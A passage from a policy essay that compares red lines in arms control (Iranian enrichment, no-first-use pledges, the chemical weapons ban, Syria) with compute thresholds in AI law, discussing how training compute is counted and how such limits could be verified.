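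The percentages give a misleading idea of how far each step goes. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. The last column below shows the effort this takes, calculated with the standard formula and assuming the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Other atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work of reaching 90 percent |
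|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | 0% |
| 5% | 133 | 67% |
| 20% | 28 | 89% |
| 60% | 5 | 97% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated in *A Redline for Iran?* that, as of late 2021, Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in as little as a month. Every president since George W. Bush had kept military force as an option without having to decide exactly what would trigger it. Brewer and Miller urged the Biden administration to decide which Iranian advances were worth threatening force to prevent. One possible line was enrichment to 90 percent, which inspectors could check for. Iran would probably have needed another year or two to build a weapon that a missile could carry, but inspectors did not track that work. The drawback of a line at 90 percent is that a country at 60 percent has already done nearly all the enrichment needed to reach 90.

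The American and Israeli governments had long disagreed about where to draw the line. Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama's position, "no Iranian nuclear weapon", with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". Capability grows by degrees, so Netanyahu's line needed further definition, while Obama's depended on detecting work that a state would do in secret. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argued that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on finding a red line. In his view, governments like tangible indicators and neglect the other side's goals, which determine how much those indicators matter.

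In early 2023 inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran called an accident. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) urged the United States to identify and declare a red line and prepare to enforce it, after American intelligence reported that Iran was better positioned to build a nuclear device. In April 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, but a month later he called enrichment itself the red line and ruled out even 1 percent.

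Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had not openly enriched uranium to 90 percent, and the American director of national intelligence had testified in March that it was not building a weapon. The United States had not committed itself to a 90 percent line, so the strikes were not a fair test of one. But Iran could reasonably conclude that stopping short of 90 percent had not protected it, which makes any later promise tied to a red line harder to believe.

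The bombing also weakened verification. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as of 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Iran also declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has not let inspectors in (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The inspectors do not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

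The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. After an April ceasefire, Iran still insisted on its right to enrich, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. A June memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran left the rest of the programme to two months of further talks.

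They had still not settled it in late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". *Trump seeks 'permanent' deal to prevent Iranian nuclear weapon* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted a "permanent" agreement but did not spell out its terms. Until inspectors return, other governments cannot reliably tell whether Iran is complying with any enrichment limit, be it zero, 3.67 or 90 percent.

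### The case for leaving a line unclear

An opponent that knows exactly where a red line lies also knows how far it can safely go. In 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it, just below the point at which Iran would have enough 20 percent enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran kept its usable stock below that amount by converting some of the uranium to another chemical form. But it also installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which brought it closer to a bomb without crossing the line. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes the nuclear threshold as a growing challenge for policymakers.

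Drawing a line can also suggest that everything outside it is permitted. In a January 1950 speech, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a Pacific defence perimeter that did not include South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Many people blamed the speech, although North Korea's leaders had already been seeking Soviet support for an invasion.

Public threats carry other risks, which Altman and Powers described in *When Redlines Fail* in early 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. They warned that an adversary can ignore a red line, and the government that drew it must then act or look weak. A public threat can also provoke resistance, and a government that punishes too early leaves its opponent with less reason to comply. They opposed sanctions before an invasion and recommended making clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia attacked and as light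 as possible if it did not. Russia invaded within weeks, so the threats it faced were not enough to deter it, but we can't tell from this whether earlier sanctions would have worked better.

Whether ambiguity restrains an opponent depends partly on the size of the penalty. Suppose the opponent can take up to 15 units of something, each worth 1 to it, and will suffer a penalty if it takes more than the line allows. If it knows the line is at 10 and the penalty is 8, it takes 10, because taking all 15 would gain it only 5 more and bring a penalty of 8.

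Now suppose the challenger knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any whole number from 5 to 15. Each unit beyond 5 adds a 1-in-11 chance of the penalty. With a penalty of 20, the expected loss from each extra unit is about 1.8, against a gain of 1, so the challenger stops at 5 and ambiguity has worked better than a clear line. With a penalty of 8, the expected loss is only about 0.7, so the challenger takes all 15 and almost certainly crosses the line, causing a confrontation that a clear line would have prevented. Ambiguity therefore suits a government with a heavy and credible punishment. If the challenger doubts that the punishment will come, the effective penalty is smaller and ambiguity may backfire.

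Governments can also state clearly what they forbid while leaving their response vague. The North Atlantic Treaty commits its members to respond to an armed attack on any one of them, but lets each member decide what action is necessary. On 4 September 1962 Kennedy called Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba unacceptable and warned only that "the gravest issues would arise". Khrushchev deployed the missiles anyway, but the vague warning left Kennedy free to choose a naval blockade over an air strike.

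Research on eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis found that leaders often combined a clear demand with an unclear consequence. Threats of economic sanctions show a similar pattern. Of those made by governments between 1971 and 2000, 74 percent specified the demand and 47 percent specified the penalty. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often, though this may be partly because governments state their demands more exactly when they expect to get them.

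Most of these examples involve one strong government deterring another. Under many proposed AI agreements, several parties would have to respond together. If the forbidden act is vaguely defined, each party also has to guess whether the others think the line has been crossed. Vagueness about the penalty does less harm, but the parties still have to agree on what to do.

### Promises not to go first

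A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. China made a pledge without exceptions on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964. The Soviet Union followed in 1982, and Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993. India proposed a pledge in 1999 and adopted it in 2003, but reserved the right to answer a biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

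A no-first-use pledge has much of what Schelling looked for in a limit. It is based on a difference in kind, and it is easy to remember. In a war, the whole world would probably know who had used a nuclear weapon first. But other countries need to know beforehand whether the pledge will hold, and no inspector can observe what a government will decide in a crisis. The wording also leaves some cases unclear, such as whether a country breaks the pledge if it fires because it believes enemy missiles are about to launch.

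Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, found that adversaries tend to believe no-first-use pledges when the countries already have fairly good relations or when the country making the pledge lacks the military means to strike first. The pledge adds little in either case, because the adversary already had reason to feel safe.

The United States and its allies thought the Soviet pledge met neither condition. The two blocs were on bad terms, and Soviet forces in Europe had thousands of nuclear weapons suited to a first strike. Western officials largely dismissed the pledge as propaganda. After the Cold War, East German military records showed that the Warsaw Pact had kept rehearsing early use of nuclear weapons against the West. The records gave the sceptics good reason to think they had been right, although plans and exercises do not prove what Soviet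 leaders would have ordered, and Soviet generals had also been preparing to fight longer without nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can observe a country's military posture more easily than its intentions. China and India, which have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, long kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles, which would have made a surprise attack slow and easier to detect. The wording of China's pledge has not changed, but American analysts have become more doubtful of it as China has built hundreds of missile silos and put more of its force on alert. Pakistan has never been willing to rely on India's pledge. Rivals also can't easily observe how an AI developer intends to behave in a future emergency, so they are likely to judge its promises by what its equipment and staff would allow it to do.

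### Banning gas

The chemical weapons ban covers a whole type of weapon, but governments took almost a century to close its gaps. At The Hague in 1899, many states renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war, and it killed around 90,000 people.

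The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war by any method. It did not ban making or storing gas, and many states reserved the right to retaliate with it, so in practice the protocol worked much like a no-first-use pledge. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Both had signed the protocol, though Japan had not ratified it. Neither faced an opponent that could retaliate with gas.

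Iraq broke the ban repeatedly during its war with Iran in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iranian troops, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed as many as 5,000 people. The rule was clear and the evidence was good. But as in Pakistan, the United States and several other powers had stronger reasons to overlook the breach than to punish it, because they did not want Iran to win the war.

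The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. This definition covers new substances and delivery methods, which closes the gap that Germany exploited. But it also makes it harder to judge whether possessing a chemical breaks the ban. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water, and a tank of it looks the same whatever its owner intends. An AI rule that banned systems built for a dangerous purpose would face a similar trade-off between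 covering every case and being easy to verify.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 Obama told reporters that he would reconsider using force in Syria's civil war if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The category of weapon was clear, but "a whole bunch" left the amount unclear. Reports of small attacks followed over the next months. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin several times and killed 100 to 150 people. In response, the White House promised more support to the rebels.

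On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, although other counts were lower. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part. He asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

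Critics say that Obama damaged American credibility by failing to enforce his line. Others point out that air strikes could not have removed anything like 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The research on the Cuban missile crisis describes "windows of credibility", short periods after a breach when the violator fears retaliation and will make concessions to avoid it. Syria fits that account, since its government gave up most of a valuable arsenal while American ships were in position to strike.

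The settlement did not last. Syrian forces began dropping chlorine on towns in 2014. Chlorine had not been among the chemicals Syria declared, and attacks that killed a few people at a time did not seem to justify reopening the crisis. Syria had also kept some sarin, and an attack with it killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Within days, President Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian air base, and in 2018 American, British and French forces struck again after an attack on Douma. Schneider and Lütkefend, at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, about 90 percent of them after Ghouta.

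Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the findings and in late 2017 vetoed the renewal of the UN body that identified who was responsible. OPCW members gave that task to their own inspectors in 2018, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might be linked to the chemical programme. The old government had declared fewer than thirty.

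### Which laws of war states keep

Famous breaches can give a distorted picture of compliance, because restraint rarely makes news. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, looked for patterns across the wars between states from 1900 to 1991. For each pair of opponents, he rated each side's compliance with the law in nine areas, on a four-step scale from full compliance to none. The areas included chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners of war, conduct at sea and the treatment of civilians.

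States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. A state's conduct also tended to follow its opponent's, and this link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification made democracies more likely to comply, but made little difference to other states when their opponents had not also ratified. The results suggest that treaties work partly by making clear to each side what to expect and what will bring retaliation.

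The record on gas does not prove that a categorical rule causes restraint. Many countries at war had no chemical weapons, and armies often found gas less useful than explosives. Soldiers in every war have chances to mistreat prisoners and civilians, and sometimes strong incentives, so Morrow's comparison can't fully separate the effect of a rule's clarity from the effect of the temptation to break it.

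His explanation depends more on who can break the rule. A gas attack normally needs a decision by senior commanders, so the other side can treat it as government policy and respond. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner, and the enemy may not know whether he was acting on orders. Retaliation may then punish a government that was trying to prevent the killing. In AI, a large training run resembles the gas attack, because it needs approval and money from the top of an organisation. Misuse of a model that thousands of people can download is more like killing a prisoner, and rivals would find it harder to hold any one government responsible.

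## Compute thresholds in law

Only well-funded organisations can carry out large training runs, so legislators have used the size of a run to identify the developers they want to regulate. Unlike the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests, their thresholds let a developer train as large a model as it likes. Exceeding one only brings duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. The laws provide some evidence of whether lawmakers converge on one number and whether that number identifies the right models, but none of whether rivals would stop at it, because no law has required them to.

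### Seven rules and two numbers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notify the European Commission, test for dangers, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
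| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to California's | Enacted, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to California's | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Large developers publish a safety framework; the very largest also hire licensed auditors | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10<sup>25</sup> | Undergo checks by outside evaluators | Leaked October 2026, under revision |

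The European threshold is a default to which the Commission can make exceptions in both directions. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Because one regulator makes these decisions, the threshold avoids the problem that Hoffman and colleagues found in numbers that several parties have to enforce together. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

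A lower European threshold helps decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose", a status that brings lighter duties such as keeping technical documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models that generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold, too, is only a guide. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to forecast the weather does not qualify, because it does one narrow job.

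In California, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The FRONTIER Act would put the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold into federal law, though officials could adjust it by regulation (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

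Anthropic's draft bill is the exception among the American texts because it uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> rather than 10<sup>26</sup>. The company had been circulating the draft privately in Congress when the news outlet Politico published it. Blocking a model under the draft would be hard, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'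 approach*. If Congress passed it, a law that uses 10<sup>25</sup> would therefore replace three that use 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Whether lawmakers copied each other

In the United States, later rules plainly reused an earlier threshold. The Biden administration introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in its 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the figure. The administration used it again to identify "controlled models" in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California adopted the number in September 2025, even though President Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's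 law inspired those in New York and Illinois.

New York's original act covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with smaller models derived from them. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording.

This is some evidence of a focal point. Legislators who had each worked out where danger begins would be very unlikely to have all chosen the same figure, and Schelling's theory would explain why they kept using it after the order that introduced it had ended. But unlike the people in Schelling's puzzles, the drafters could read each other's work, and copying a definition saves effort. They also had little to lose from a mismatch. California's law works about as well if New York picks another number, whereas a developer that pauses alone may lose its market. The copying shows that 10<sup>26</sup> is salient among American lawmakers, but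 it doesn't show that rival powers would settle on it.

Europe and the United States have different thresholds partly because they started with different targets. The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP was just below the most capable model of 2023, GPT-4, which was released that March and is the earliest model that the research group Epoch AI counts above 10<sup>25</sup>. The American order set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, aiming at models that did not yet exist. Nothing has since forced the two to match. A company above 10<sup>26</sup> is also above 10<sup>25</sup>, so it can obey both sets of rules, and each set has its own enforcer. An international ceiling would need a single number, because a training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be allowed under a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> but not under one of 10<sup>25</sup>.

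All these thresholds are whole powers of ten. No law sets one at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is about halfway between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> on a logarithmic scale. The Commission moved its threshold for general-purpose models from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup>, and Anthropic wanted the American threshold lowered by a factor of ten. Using only powers of ten leaves few candidates to argue over, as Schelling observed of round numbers in other bargaining, but it also makes every concession at least tenfold.

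### How the counting rule can decide a case

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

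Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) trains on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>). The formula gives 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about seven times the European threshold but 28 percent short of the American one. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. They may also have used another model to write some of the training text (synthetic data). If these two activities add 40 percent to the compute, the total is 1.008 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, just over the American threshold.

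California's definition expressly includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning but does not mention synthetic data. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for 25 of the extra 40 percent and synthetic data for the other 15. A developer that counts only reinforcement learning would get 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> and conclude that its model is not a frontier model. A regulator that counts both would conclude that it is one. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read it, do include synthetic data, so a European developer has less room to exclude it.

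The total in the example exceeds the American threshold by less than 1 percent, and few estimates are that accurate. The Commission accepts a figure that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent. Its guidelines also allow a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the running time. Running 20,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 40 percent of top speed for 104 days also comes to about 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An outsider might know every figure except the 40 percent. If that share could be anything from 35 to 45 percent, the total, including the extra training, lies between 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.13 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

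Outsiders' estimates can be off by much more if they don't know the model's design. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters belong in the formula. If the model above used an eighth of its parameters for each token, the first stage of training would take 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. A rival that knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute eightfold.

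A regulator with access to the developer's records can settle most of these questions by publishing detailed rules for counting compute. Rivals without that access would need another way to check a count, which is a separate technical problem.

### Capable models that fall below the line

A compute threshold covers every dangerous model only if dangerous abilities require at least that much compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and doubted that the thresholds then in use would do much to reduce risk. Developers have at least three ways to build a capable model below the threshold.

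One way to stay under a compute threshold is to train more efficiently. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, an ability that first needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need only 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later, while the legal threshold would still be 10<sup>26</sup>. The threshold may also encourage this. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to use less compute to avoid scrutiny, in addition to the existing incentive to cut costs. The effect is hard to isolate, since a company that uses less compute to save money looks the same as one that does so to avoid the rule.

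Developers can also stay under a threshold through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A 30-billion-parameter model that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs only 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the formula, even if its teacher took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the European guidelines add the original model's compute to the small model's total. New York's provision on distilled models would have narrowed the same gap, but the amendments that aligned the state with California removed it. The European method is hard to apply when the teacher belongs to a competitor, because the developer of the small model may not know how much compute to add.

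The last route is to use the compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which can greatly improve the answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write an answer of 500 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. None of the compute used to run the model counts towards a training threshold. Reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason does count, at least in California, but it may take little compute compared with running the model for its users later.

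A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, since computing power keeps getting cheaper. Rijo reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by June 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model released above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models available at the time.

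### What the leading models really use

On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, who had been President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part, he asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. In remarks covered by EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that small developers would struggle to absorb the cost of compliance and that large laboratories would gain an advantage over them.

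Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI ability, and some had used considerably less compute than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

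The two claims are compatible, because Sacks was describing the leading models across the industry and McCandlish was describing most of one company's models. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, noted that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. He guessed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for one version of Fable and 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for a run planned for January 2027. If he is right, 10<sup>27</sup> is a reasonable round figure for the largest upcoming runs, while several models close to the frontier are below 10<sup>26</sup>. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders can't check Sacks's claim or McCandlish's.

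Such guesses are uncertain. Nesov estimated that the initial training of one group of Claude models, Opus 4, used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but he now thinks some of them probably used less than 10<sup>26</sup>, which would make his first estimate more than three times too high for those models. In the earlier example of developers enforcing a limit on each other, an error of a factor of two was enough to undo their pause. Epoch AI's counts also depend partly on outside estimates, so they may include some models that belong below the threshold.

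Sacks and McCandlish are also worried about different mistakes. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would catch small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> costs about $140 million. McCandlish objects that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss capable models. He says an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that number alone. Both men can be right, in which case no single compute threshold would satisfy them.

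Anthropic backed California's law in 2025 and described its 10<sup>26</sup> threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic now trains efficiently enough to keep many of its models below 10<sup>26</sup>. This makes the proposal look less self-serving than Sacks suggests, although a rich company can bear the extra cost more easily than a start-up.

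### A crude filter

Supporters of compute thresholds see them as a way to choose which models to test, not as a good measure of danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, defends them as the first of two stages. Regulators test the models above the threshold, and then restrict a model only if the tests find something dangerous. Without the first stage, the article argues, every new model would need expensive testing, which would hurt start-ups most.

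The other advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. The European duty to notify applies as soon as a developer knows its model will exceed the threshold. The number of users or the harm a model has caused can be measured only after release, too late to prevent the first disaster. The European Commission gives a more practical reason for using compute, which is that it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

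The argument for a filter depended on new dangers appearing first in the models with the most compute. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when the best language models had consistently been the largest. McCandlish's disclosure weakens it, because a filter at 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed some of the leading models of 2026. A filter at 10<sup>25</sup> might still have caught them, but it would also have required testing many ordinary models. Transformer anticipated part of the problem and suggested also covering models that match the abilities of those above the threshold, though it admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

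### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

| | Training compute | Revenue | Capability score | Designation by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discreteness** | Low | Low | Low, unless the test is pass or fail | High |
| **Salience** | Moderate, thanks to powers of ten | Low | Low | High once published |
| **Precision** | High if the counting rule is complete | High | Varies with the test | High after the decision, low before |
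| **Verifiability** | Good for a regulator with records, poor for rivals | High for audited companies | Poor until after training | High, because the decision is public |
| **Completeness** | Low and falling | Low | High for the dangers it covers | High if the regulator acts in time |

Revenue is easy to check and largely answers Sacks's objection. On its own it would be a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with no customers can train a powerful model, and a large retailer's model may be harmless. California and New York use revenue only to decide which developers above the compute threshold face the heaviest duties, so a developer with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue avoids those duties.

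Capability scores come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the government's AI testing centre to write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. Such a rule would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But nobody can be sure of a model's score until the model exists, and a half-hearted test gives a low score. Any cutoff score would also be arbitrary, as a compute threshold is, and choosing a round number would help less because no test is as established as the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

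Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits partly on this basis. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measure would capture gains in efficiency, because a lower loss shows up however little compute the developer used. It would not capture what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

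Designation does best on most of the features because it turns a disputed measurement into a public ruling, much like the inspector's verdict in Hoffman and colleagues' theory. The European Commission can already designate models below 10<sup>25</sup>. But developers can't work out their own position beforehand, and a slow regulator may designate a model months after release. Companies in Europe have to accept the Commission's decision, but the American and Chinese governments probably wouldn't treat it as neutral.

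### What happens when the number changes

Most of these laws provide for revision. The Commission must adjust the European threshold when technology requires it. California requires a yearly review of its definitions but does not require changing them. People who want a different threshold disagree about whether it should be higher or lower. Transformer proposed one that rises slowly, so that it covers only a handful of leading developers, while McCandlish wants a lower one.

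They disagree because they want the threshold to track different things. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise as the largest runs grow, while one meant to cover any model above a given level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year the largest runs grow fourfold and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third. After two years, a threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> would need to be 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> for the first purpose and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the second. A law that left it at 10<sup>26</sup> would then be too low for the first and too high for the second.

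A single regulator can easily revise a threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the European Commission's consultation draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10<sup>22</sup>. The final text three months later raised it to 10<sup>23</sup>, and developers only had to read the new figure. The Commission had noticed that its examples below 10<sup>23</sup> were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not want to cover.

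Parties that enforce a number together need more stability. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers will accept the losses from a boycott today only if they expect the same rule to protect them later. Anyone who lowers the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> because training has become more efficient will face the same argument for 10<sup>24</sup> after the next tenfold improvement. Like Schelling's negotiator who drops from 50 percent to 49, they will have shown that the old number was not a stopping place. Something similar may already be happening in Washington, where bill after bill used 10<sup>26</sup> with little challenge until Anthropic proposed a second number and Sacks replied that the frontier was really at a third.

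A formula announced in advance might work better, since everyone could expect each change. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. But applying the formula requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the company that carried it out has commercial reasons to keep secret.

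## Technical studies of whether an AI limit can be verified

Rivals that agreed to limit training runs would need a way to measure runs that companies keep secret. Engineers have proposed many methods and have begun testing a few on real chips. Their studies are evidence of what an outsider could see, but they don't show how much a government would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and warns that they may matter sooner than the technical ones.

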